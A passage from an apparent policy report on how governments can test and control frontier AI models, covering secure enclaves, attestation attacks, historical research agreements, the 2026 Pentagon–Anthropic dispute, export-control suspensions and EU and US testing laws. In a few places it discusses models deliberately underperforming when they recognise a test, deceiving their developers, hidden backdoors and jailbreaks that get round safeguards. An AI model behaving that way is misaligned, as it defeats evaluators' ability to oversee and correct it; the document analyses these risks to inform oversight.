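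However, the announcement describes modest first uses. It mentions measuring AI's effect on workforce productivity and says the research is expected to inform voluntary standards. No AI developer is a party to the agreement, so nobody has promised to put a frontier model into the system once it works. A productivity study is still a sensible place to start, because an employer's records are sensitive enough to make the test realistic, and a leak would do far less harm than the loss of a frontier model's weights.

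### Matching the tested model to the released one

An attestation can prove that a particular file of weights was tested, but not that the company will release the same file. An obvious remedy is to compare the hash, or digital fingerprint, of the tested weights with that of the released model's weights.

This is easy for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the file and compute the hash. For a closed model, the company itself would compute the hash. A government could ask the company to also run its public service on hardware that issues attestations, so that each server would report which weights it had loaded. That would be a large demand, because it would affect every machine that serves the model, while the test itself might need only a few.

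An exact fingerprint can also show only that a model has changed, not whether the change matters. Companies often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it costs less to run, and even a tiny change of this kind produces an entirely different hash. The company could submit the rounded version for testing too, or the two sides could agree in advance on a list of permitted changes and have the enclave make them and record the new hash. They would also need to fingerprint the standing instructions, filters and tools around the model, because these can change its behaviour even when the weights stay the same.

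A cheaper method compares behaviour. An evaluator keeps a set of prompts from the test, sends the same ones to the public service and looks for differences in the answers. Suppose the tested model chose answer A to some question 60% of the time and the released model chooses it 50% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, she needs about 385 answers from each:

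(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

This method is affordable and needs nothing from the company except an ordinary account. It works best when the evaluator tested the finished product, since the filters on the public version will change some answers. It will miss a change that affects only rare prompts, such as a backdoor. Exact fingerprints would catch that change if the company attached them to its servers.

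### Weak tests, hostile hosts and computing bills

An enclave can show that 400 agreed questions ran on an agreed model, but even with better cryptography it cannot show that the questions were the right ones or that the evaluator got the model's best performance. If a developer had trained the model to do badly on anything that looked like a test, the enclave would still sign the low score. NHS Digital's review of the Royal Free project had a similar gap, because it was correct about the data centre but the problem was elsewhere. Evaluators can reduce these risks by choosing the questions themselves, keeping some in reserve, and insisting on fine-tuning as part of the agreed program.

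Both sides also have to trust the chip maker to have designed the isolation properly and kept its signing keys safe. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail. They used less than $1,000 of equipment to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory and extract the keys that sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can forge the attestation that step 4 depends on.

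The attack requires physical access to the machine, so the choice of host matters. A company hosting the test could target the agency's questions, and an agency hosting it could target the company's weights. A third party's data centre, with both sides' seals and cameras on the rack, would be safer. A neutral third party may be hard to find, because the largest cloud companies have invested in AI developers or build frontier models themselves.

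Somebody also has to pay for secure testing. GPT-2 fits easily on one chip, but a frontier model needs many, and they all have to sit inside the protected area and encrypt the data they exchange. Long tasks add to the cost. Suppose an evaluator sets a model 500 tasks and allows ten attempts at each, and each attempt uses two million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). At $10 per million tokens, the run's ten billion tokens would cost $100,000, or 1% of the American testing centre's annual budget. Machines that no other customer can share would cost extra.

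If the company pays, it gains some influence over how many attempts the evaluator can afford, but if the agency pays, it will test fewer models or test them less thoroughly. The two sides could fix the amount of computing in advance, as part of their step 2 commitments, and have the company put the money into an account the evaluator controls. DeepMind did something like this for its panel, on a much smaller scale, when it gave the reviewers the £50,000 and let them decide how to spend it.

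## Power to restrict, suspend or stop

If an evaluator discovers just before launch that a model helps people break into hospital computers, the public partner's options depend on what it wants to control. It can nearly always end its own participation, and the usual CRADA requires only 30 days' notice, but it then loses access to the model while the company continues to sell it. It may be able to limit how the company uses their joint results. Stopping the company's own product is much harder, and none of the AI agreements described so far gives a government that power.

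The US government used joint results as a lever in the late 1990s, in an agreement about a new way of making computer chips.

### The lithography agreement of 1997

Chip makers use light to print circuits onto silicon, a process called lithography, and finer circuits generally need light of a shorter wavelength. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a very short wavelength, but it is hard to work with because air and glass absorb it. Three US national laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley, had spent years on this problem when the Energy Department cut their funding in the mid-1990s. Intel paid to keep the researchers together while it arranged a larger effort.

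In March 1997 the laboratories signed a CRADA with EUV LLC, an Intel-led consortium that included the chip makers AMD and Motorola. The companies committed $250 million, according to VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2024). Semiconductor Digest's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997) reported that the money was to cover all of the laboratories' costs for three years and that other US firms could join for at least $5 million.

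In return the consortium got access to more than 100 researchers and the rights to all the EUV inventions that came out of the project. VerWey reports that the Energy Department kept a free right to use the technology for defence. (The department's model agreement at the time, described by Schacht and McLoughlin (1998), in *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology*, gave the government a broader licence that was not limited to defence.)

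The government's control came from a "net U.S. benefit" clause, which committed the participants to use the results to support American manufacturing. The clause soon mattered because the consortium wanted to license the technology to the makers of the best lithography machines, most of which were foreign firms. Nikon of Japan had 50% of the world market, Canon 29%, and a Dutch firm now called ASML 10%. All the American makers together had less than 10%.

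Four Democrats in the House of Representatives sent the energy secretary 23 questions that October. AIP's *Congressional Challenge to DOE/Intel CRADA; DOE Hearing* (1997) reported that they feared foreign manufacturers would benefit most and objected to letting foreign companies into defence laboratories. Supporters replied that the consortium was paying for the work and was entitled to look for the best equipment maker. They thought the manufacturing terms and existing export controls gave enough protection.

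The critics got much of what they wanted with Japan, since the government prevented the consortium from licensing Japanese lithography firms. It was more flexible about the Netherlands. At Intel's urging, ASML joined in 1999 over the objections of some US officials, and it made three promises in exchange:

- to build a factory in the United States comparable in scale to its Dutch one;
- to buy 55% of the components for its future commercial EUV machines from US suppliers;
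- to share the EUV technology from its European research programme.

The government was contributing no new money, but it had substantial influence because its laboratories had people and knowledge that the companies could not easily get elsewhere.

The influence also had a drawback. A former head of EUV LLC later wrote that shutting out the Japanese suppliers had prevented a competitive market from developing, and ASML is now the only company that sells EUV machines. VerWey gives several other reasons for that monopoly, including ASML's acquisitions, heavy investment by its customers and its rivals' decisions to pursue other technologies. Nikon kept developing its own EUV machine until 2011, so withholding the joint results may have slowed it but did not keep it out of the field.

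### Whether ASML kept its promises

ASML manufactures in the United States, but there is little evidence on whether its American plant is comparable to the Dutch one. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Deputy Secretary Don Graves joins Dutch Semiconductor Equipment Company ASML* announced a $200 million expansion of the plant, in Wilton, Connecticut, but gives no basis for comparing the two. A single EUV machine reportedly cost $350 million in 2023, more than the expansion.

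The sources conflict on whether the machines contained enough American content to fall under US export controls. VerWey writes that the promise guaranteed they would. In 2018, however, the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, and US officials looked for a way to block the sale. They could have required an American licence if US-made parts accounted for more than 25% of the machine's value, but a Commerce Department audit found that the parts fell short of that threshold, according to one person cited in Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*.

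The audit's finding that a machine had less than 25% American content suggests, but does not quite prove, that ASML missed the 55% target. The export rule measured the value of parts made in the United States, while the promise concerned components from US suppliers, which may make their parts abroad or sell ASML many cheap ones. Some accounts also limit the promise to machines that ASML sold in the United States. Still, the audit makes it doubtful that ASML did what American officials thought it had promised. Neither VerWey nor Reuters mentions a penalty for missing the target.

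The United States stopped the sale by diplomacy instead. The secretary of state pressed the Dutch prime minister about it in June 2019, and in July the White House gave him an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. ASML's export licence had expired unused at the end of June, and the Dutch government did not renew it. The Energy Department had bargained with ASML over the laboratories' research twenty years earlier, but American officials still needed the Dutch government to stop the sale of the finished machine.

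### March-in rights

The US government has a further power over inventions that it paid for. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a university or company can usually keep the patent on something it invents with federal money. March-in rights are an exception. They let the funding agency require the owner to license the invention to somebody else, on any of four grounds:

1. The owner has not taken effective steps to put the invention to practical use, and is not likely to do so within a reasonable time.
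2. The owner is not reasonably meeting a health or safety need.
3. Federal regulations require some public use of the invention, and the owner is not reasonably providing it.
4. The owner has not obtained a required promise of American manufacture, or a licensee has broken one.

Anyone can ask an agency to march in, and most petitions have concerned expensive drugs. The argument is usually about the first ground, because the law defines practical use partly as making the benefits "available to the public on reasonable terms". Some argue that a very high price is not a reasonable term. Others argue, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pricing and March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* explains, that a drug on sale meets that definition whatever its price.

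The National Institutes of Health has consistently taken the second view. It rejected petitions about HIV treatments, and about the prostate cancer drug Xtandi in 2016 and 2023. In December 2023, NIST published draft guidance that would have let agencies consider price, but it had not finished the guidance two years later. According to the grant-software company Granted AI, the Commerce Department sent Harvard a letter in August 2025 that opened a march-in proceeding over the university's patents. GAO's *Information on Draft Guidance to Assert Government Rights Based on Price* (February 2026) reported that no agency had ever exercised the right.

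The march-in power applies only to inventions made with federal money, so an agency could not use it on a model that a company trained at its own expense, even if government scientists use the model afterwards. If the company had trained the model with a method that a national laboratory invented, the government might have some say over the method, but the company could switch to another method for its next model.

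The remedy is also the wrong one. March-in rights add a second maker, which is useful when the first will not produce enough of a vaccine. If a model is dangerous, allowing another company to make it as well only increases the danger. (A patent licence would not oblige the first company to hand over its weights either.)

The lithography terms went further than march-in rights, since they applied to ASML's own commercial machines. But ASML agreed to the terms because it wanted what the laboratories had. A frontier developer may want the laboratories' data, scientists or reputation, but it can build and sell its model without them.

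### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government put pressure on Anthropic, first as a customer and then as a regulator. The customer was the Defense Department, which had used the company's Claude models for military purposes since 2024.

Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for the surveillance of Americans. Tom's Hardware's *US judge sides with Anthropic* reports that the government wanted to be able to use Claude in any way it deemed lawful. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, so the immediate dispute was about who should decide which uses to allow. President Trump accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the government by dictating military policy, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

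There are reasonable arguments for and against letting a supplier restrict lawful government uses of its model. Voters cannot remove a software supplier as they can a president, and a commander does not want to learn during an operation that the supplier objects to it. On the other hand, a model may not be reliable enough for some lawful uses, and the company may know more about that than its customer. Companies are also normally free to decide what they sell and on what terms.

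A government department can buy from somebody else when a supplier refuses its terms. The Pentagon started to do this, but it also tried to penalise Anthropic. On 27 February, President Trump announced on social media that federal agencies were to stop using the company's products. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage what they sell. The Pentagon wanted to stop all its suppliers from contracting with the company, according to Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

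*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains that the Pentagon sent two letters under two different laws. Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| First decision | Judge Rita Lin blocked it in late March | Three judges declined to block it on 8 April |
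| Next step | Lin ruled it unlawful on 27 August | The judges heard arguments on 19 May; the case was still pending in late August |

Lin wrote in March that the Pentagon had no legitimate basis to infer from Anthropic's open insistence on usage limits that the company "might become a saboteur" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). By August she also had evidence that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after applying the label, which she found inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

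The judges in Washington, by contrast, at first thought the balance favoured the government. They gave more weight to the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict than to the financial harm to one company. At the May hearing, two of the three judges questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

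NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government's lawyers told Lin AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. This is partly true, since even an evaluator with the weights can miss a backdoor. But the argument would apply to every developer's models, including the ones the Pentagon bought instead, so it better supports inspecting suppliers more closely than blacklisting the one that stated its conditions openly.

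Lin's ruling does not oblige the Pentagon to use Claude. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said in June that the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to other systems, according to MeriTalk. In early September, a week after the ruling, he announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). He presumably meant the designation then before the appeals court, which Lin's ruling did not cover.

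### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

While that litigation continued, the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market. On 9 June 2026, the company launched Claude Fable 5 and expanded access to Claude Mythos 5, which had advanced cyber capabilities. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company would need an export licence before sharing either model with any foreign national, anywhere in the world.

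This was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for something it could otherwise do without one. According to Just Security, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The trade site Cyber Security News reports that the letter to Anthropic relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, including a section on interim controls for emerging technologies.

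US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, known as a "deemed export". The order therefore covered foreign customers in California and Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably screen users by nationality, it switched both models off for everyone (Tech Policy Press). Its other models stayed available.

The government believed that people could bypass the models' safeguards and use them for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that, as far as it knew, officials had learned of only one potential jailbreak, and that it had received only "verbal evidence" of that. It called the order a misunderstanding and said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (LBC (2026)).

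Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that he would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models' guardrails. He said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said this was a job for another part of the Commerce Department and named CAISI, according to S&P Global. He did not make clear how much CAISI had tested the two models or what it had found.

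The legal basis was open to challenge. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it, since customers receive the model's answers while the weights stay on the company's servers. The government could perhaps have argued that certain answers were controlled technology, but the letter identified none and applied to the models as a whole. BIS had also said that potential access to technology is not in itself a release of it. The essay considers whether the department could have added the models to its list of controlled items instead.

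Anthropic sent staff to Washington to negotiate, and on 30 June, after 18 days, it announced that the government had lifted the restrictions. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

### Control without a contract

The terms of testing agreements are weak, but a government can have power over a frontier model without a contract, as the June suspension showed. The Commerce Department forced two commercial products offline almost at once with a letter that did not rely on any agreement with Anthropic. The no-licensing clause of Executive Order 14409 did not prevent this, because the department's power came from a different law.

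This power was imprecise, though. The letter restricted foreigners, and Americans lost access to the models only because of how Anthropic signed up its customers. A developer that verified citizenship could have kept selling to Americans, including any who wanted to attack a hospital. The letter also did not provide CAISI with a copy of either model to test. In principle, the government could have made a new test a condition of an export licence, but that is an indirect way to get one. A contract could be much more precise, for example by requiring a ten-day delay while evaluators check a repair.

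Critics from both parties and from industry accepted that the government might sometimes need to act. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Defense One (2026) that the government must be able to "evaluate and even block" advanced models in extraordinary situations, but complained that this decision did not follow a clear, consistent process. Bennie Thompson, a Democratic congressman, called the approach "ad hoc" and said political appointees were making decisions that experts should make. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House homeland security committee, thought the concern about cyber abilities was legitimate but warned against cutting off American defenders who need the best tools (Digital Health Insights).

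Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", in a statement that Cyber Daily quoted.

The government can answer that this sort of process takes time. A working jailbreak can spread online within hours, and those who know how serious it is may be unable to describe it publicly without helping attackers. If officials are wrong, they can restore access within weeks, as they did here, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a power grid. This is a good argument for acting quickly and keeping the jailbreak secret, but a weaker one for giving the company only a verbal account of the evidence, since the company was best able to fix the problem.

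### The company's veto

The Pentagon dispute partly supports a second common belief, that companies keep a veto through their terms of use. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions despite months of pressure from its largest possible customer. If higher courts uphold Lin's ruling, it would also make refusal safer for other companies.

But Anthropic could only refuse to supply Claude. It could not stop the Pentagon from using another company's model for the same purposes. The further a developer is ahead of its competitors, the stronger this kind of veto is. The veto also depends on the company knowing how the customer uses the model, which is difficult when the model runs on a classified network like the one at Los Alamos. If agencies manage to write NSPM-11's assurance terms into their contracts, the veto will be weaker still.

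Terms of use gave Anthropic no protection against the Commerce Department, because an export control applies regardless of what the company has agreed to.

A company's veto is most secure in safety testing. If it does not want an evaluator to fine-tune its unreleased model, it can decline to send the model. In the first half of 2026 the US government tried to cut Anthropic off from military business and briefly shut down its best products, but neither the supply-chain designation nor the export letter required Anthropic to give evaluators anything. The government still relied on Anthropic's consent to see a model before launch.

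### Whether coercion makes companies share less

The Congressional Research Service suggested in July that Congress consider how the suspension might affect industry compliance with the voluntary testing scheme. The suspension could plausibly increase or reduce compliance.

Companies may share less with CAISI because it belongs to the department that issued the June order, and Kessler named it as the place where the government assesses risk. A developer that lets CAISI look for jailbreaks now has to consider that a successful one could become grounds for a shutdown. Its lawyers might think it safest to send the model late, answer questions narrowly and write less down. That would hurt the testing that has worked best, such as UK AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards, which depended on close contact between the two teams. A company can withdraw this cooperation without breaking any agreement,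 and outsiders would probably not notice.

Companies may also share more, because a model that officials have already tested is less likely to surprise them three days after launch. A rough calculation shows how much depends on what a company expects. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance of an 18-day suspension after launch. On average, that costs it 1.8 days of sales. If early testing would reduce the chance to 4%, the expected loss falls to about 0.7 days. Saving one day of sales would not justify postponing the launch by a month, but it would justify testing that runs alongside the launch preparations. If the company instead believes that the testers' findings would be used against it, and puts the chance at 15%, the expected loss rises to 2.7 days and sharing looks like a mistake. (The true cost of a suspension is higher than this, because customers who lose a product overnight may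 not come back.)

Later events fit the second argument better, as far as outsiders can tell. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly sought approval for their lists of early users that summer, and even Meta, which had held out in June, was reportedly among the companies that accepted the White House's testing framework in August. But the companies had other reasons to accept it, such as federal contracts and the wish to shape the rules, and a company could agree to the framework and still do only the minimum under it.

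Officials could make sharing the safer choice for companies by promising that a flaw found in voluntary testing will lead first to a period for repairs. The finding would count towards an order only if the company failed to fix the flaw or released the model anyway. The promise would need an exception, because the government would have to act if testers discovered that criminals were already using the flaw. The government could write that exception down in advance and name the official who decides when it applies.

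## Access by agreement compared with access by law

A promise of time for repairs would make voluntary testing safer for companies, but any company could still decline to take part. The case for relying on agreements anyway runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments have things that AI companies want, including classified knowledge, secure machines and research contracts.
2. Companies will give governments access to their models in exchange.
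3. Repeated work builds trust and skill on both sides.
4. Access then becomes normal, and a company that withholds a model has to explain why.

### What governments have to offer

The first step is sound for nuclear weapons, where NNSA had knowledge that Anthropic could not get elsewhere. The NSA may have similar knowledge about cyberattacks. But evaluators also want to know whether a model deceives its developers or deliberately does badly when it recognises a test, and no agency is known to have secret information about either. The companies probably know more about these behaviours than the government does. If access depends on exchange, the government is therefore likely to get the least access for testing what it understands least.

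Research contracts give companies less incentive than they might seem to. In the Genesis Mission, much of the value goes to the laboratories, which use the companies' models free or at a discount. A department that has accepted a 75% discount from a company is in a weak position to ask for its training records as well.

### When one company declines

Governments can get access through exchange only if companies are willing to trade. Meta resisted testing until the summer of 2026, and Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of the British institute's pre-release tests. The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary American scheme could have gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria for covered models are too narrow.

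High participation may still leave a gap. Suppose there are seven frontier developers and each has a 90% chance of submitting its next model. If they decide independently, the chance that all seven submit is:

0.9^7 ≈ 0.48

Companies watch each other, so they are more likely to all join or all drop out than if each decided independently. A company that suspects its model will test badly also has the most reason to refuse testers access.

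### Dependence and changes of government

There is good evidence that repeated work builds skill, most clearly from UK AISI's tests of OpenAI's safeguards. But it also makes laboratories dependent on their suppliers, as Los Alamos is on OpenAI and CERN is on Microsoft, which gives them a reason to judge those suppliers leniently.

Agreements with developers outlasted a legal reporting requirement when the presidency changed. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but the memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI continued. PPC Land describes the testing order Trump signed 17 months later as reviving much the same logic.

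In this one case, the voluntary agreements outlasted the presidential mandate, but the new administration changed their purpose and stopped the public reports in 2026. A statute would be harder to undo than the agreements or the mandate because Congress would have to repeal it, though an administration that disliked it could still leave the testing office short of staff.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

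An agency that works closely with an industry may start to protect it. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress created in 1946, is the standard example. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and made the AEC responsible for both promoting the industry and regulating its safety. The commission had classified knowledge, its own national laboratories, research contracts with reactor makers and years of joint work with them. It also had a control right, since nobody could run a commercial reactor without its licence.

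The AEC still handled bad news poorly. In the mid-1960s, researchers updated an earlier estimate of the damage a major reactor accident could do. The worst case was now worse, partly because reactors had grown larger, and the AEC did not release the work until 1973. Small-scale tests in Idaho around 1970 then suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating core. The AEC held more than a year of hearings on the problem, where engineers from its own laboratories expressed doubts about the cooling systems.

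Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. Regulation went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while research and promotion went to an agency that became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

The comparison with AI testing is imperfect, because reactors change slowly and CAISI does not license models. But the AEC had much more legal power than CAISI and still had trouble accepting its own laboratories' findings. Compulsory access would not solve this problem. Who does the testing matters whether access is voluntary or compulsory, and the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and the White House all promote American AI.

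Separation also has a drawback. The nuclear regulator had to build its own research programme when much of the expertise was in another agency's laboratories, and it still pays those laboratories for some of its research. An independent AI testing office could likewise hire weapons scientists at Los Alamos without reporting to the officials who run the Genesis Mission.

### What has become normal

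Some form of outside checking had become fairly normal among American developers by late 2026. On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: the company's own monitoring, an internal team that checks it, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board.

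The accord creates no legal requirements. Because the outside auditor could be a private firm, companies could keep every promise in the accord without showing a government evaluator anything. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them.

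The accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. This is probably the most promising version of the fourth step. A company that already pays for outside audits would lose little if the law required them, and it would benefit because its competitors would have to follow the same law.

### Access under the EU AI Act

The European Union already has such a law. Article 92 of its AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models. According to the text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, the Commission may do this to check whether a company is complying with the Act, if the information it has requested is insufficient. It may also investigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

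The Commission has to consult a board of member states' representatives first. Its request for access must give the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the possible fines. Before sending it, the Commission may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include source code, weights, the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Access can extend to everything the company gives its own employees. The Commission may set minimum speeds, so a company cannot comply by offering a connection too slow to use. It can also make the company switch off logs that would record the tests, so that evaluators don't reveal their questions by running them on someone else's server.

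These rules have applied since 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, a company that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before any fine, the company gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. In urgent cases, the Commission can act sooner and keep a model off the European market if it finds an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage.

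On paper, this power is much stronger than anything in the American agreements, but it seems to apply later in a model's development. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Article 92 therefore probably does not cover an unreleased model, even a dangerous one. The emergency power may apply a little earlier, since it includes preventing a release. The Commission also needs one of the two grounds for each evaluation, so it cannot simply require a test of every new model.

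### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill for compulsory testing. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would set up an evaluation programme in the Energy Department within 90 days of becoming law. It would cover any system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over whatever the programme needed, which could include code, training data and weights.

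A developer that did not comply could not deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. For a large company, the ban on deployment is a greater threat than the minimum fine. If a company had $40 billion in annual sales, the minimum American fine would take 1,200 days to reach the European maximum of 3% of sales, or $1.2 billion.

However, the ban depends on whether the developer cooperates, not on how its model performs in testing. A developer that supplied everything required could still release a model that performed very badly. The department would send the developer a formal report on the risks, develop containment protocols, and recommend permanent rules to Congress within 360 days. The bill therefore gives the department a strong access right and some audit rights, but no control right over a cooperative company with a dangerous model.

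It also defines "deploy" as providing access outside the developer's custody, so a company could use a dangerous model internally without breaching the ban. The computing threshold could miss a capable model trained efficiently, and a new definition would require another law. The Energy Department is an awkward choice too, because although it has the laboratories and classified knowledge, it inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's job of promoting nuclear energy and now runs the Genesis Mission.

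The bill has made little progress. The latest action that LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists is the bill's referral to the Senate commerce committee on the day it was introduced. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the bill will expire then unless both houses pass it first.

Other proposals are no closer to becoming law. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service cited a civil rights bill that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft covering security testing of frontier models. The Democrats won both houses in November, and Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill for the new Congress, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, but Trump could veto it.

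### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law that goes considerably further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace development at the frontier.

In Parekh's more detailed account, developers would have to assess each frontier model from the start of training or internal use. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test for biological, cyber and loss-of-control dangers. The government could use a defined administrative process to block a training run or a release. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as bank examiners do. Anthropic has already started working with such evaluators voluntarily.

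The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own. The gap illustrates why a company might want a law. If it waits 90 days alone, its competitors use the time to catch up, but if they all have to wait, it loses much less.

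VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called on the same day for strict limits. The companies did not agree on who should enforce them. Parekh notes that OpenAI's essay named no role for the government.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to suit themselves, often at the expense of smaller rivals. The suspicion is reasonable. A large company can afford auditors and resident evaluators more easily than a new one, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had pointed out after an earlier Amodei essay that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. But Karpf reached a different conclusion from Sacks, objecting to trusting the industry to restrain itself.

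An audit that costs $1 million or more is a small expense compared with a frontier training run, so it would mostly hurt smaller companies if lawmakers extended the requirement to them. A waiting period may hurt the leading company more than its competitors, because it could lose its lead. Capture is also a danger when access is by agreement, as smaller developers' complaints about the White House framework suggest. That framework is unpublished, whereas competitors could read a statute.

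### The case against compulsion

PPC Land reports that the federal testing window shrank from 90 days in draft to 30 after objections from industry, including from Sacks. Fortune (2026) suggests that a longer period might have seemed too burdensome, and quotes Trump as not wanting to "get in the way of that lead" over China. The worry about delay is reasonable, because if a developer releases a major model every 120 days, a 90-day wait each time would take up three quarters of the interval. But compulsory access need not involve waiting. Neither Article 92 nor the Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires a company to hold every release until testing is over.

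Each extra copy of a model's weights increases the risk of theft, and the Congressional Research Service notes that a federal store of sensitive model details would attract attackers. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the energy secretary demand weights but sets no security standard for storing them. European rules require outside experts to maintain security protocols. A law could also make testing on the company's own machines the default, with logging turned off, and allow copying only in special cases.

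The voluntary scheme provides for confidentiality protections, but the order, as the White House published it, creates no right that a company could enforce in court, whereas a statute could create one.

A government can order a company to deliver a model, but it cannot easily make the company's engineers helpful. A resentful company might send ten million pages of records without a guide to them, or supply a model without mentioning the settings that make it perform best. Informal cooperation has been a large part of the British institute's success, which seems to be the best argument for keeping agreements even where a law exists.

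The European rules let the Commission appoint independent experts to make up for limited in-house expertise. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. That is sensible, but many people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with the companies that make them.

A company would gain little by moving its headquarters abroad, because the EU Act applies to models on the European market wherever their developers are based, and the American bill covers deployment in interstate or foreign commerce. A company can instead keep a product out of a market, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its Llama models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. This is less of a risk for the United States because few developers would willingly give up American customers. A national law still could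 not reach a foreign developer that sold nothing in the country, and it could do little about weights that anyone can download.

### An agreement assembled from precedents

A government without a suitable statute could still ask for much better terms than the existing agreements are known to contain. The draft below reuses terms from earlier partnerships where possible. It would need to be a binding contract rather than an MoU.

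| Clause | What it requires | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Delivery | The launch version, 30 full days before anyone outside the company gets it | The federal window has 30 days, but as a maximum. UK Biobank's nine months is a precedent for a fixed period. None guarantees government testers a minimum |
| 2. Depth of access | Ordinary and reduced-safeguard versions, fine-tuning and activations | CAISSI and UK AISI have received reduced-safeguard versions. No published agreement with a frontier developer promises the rest |
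| 3. Place of testing | A closed government machine, or an enclave with attestation | OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos; the enclave pilot with GPT-2 |
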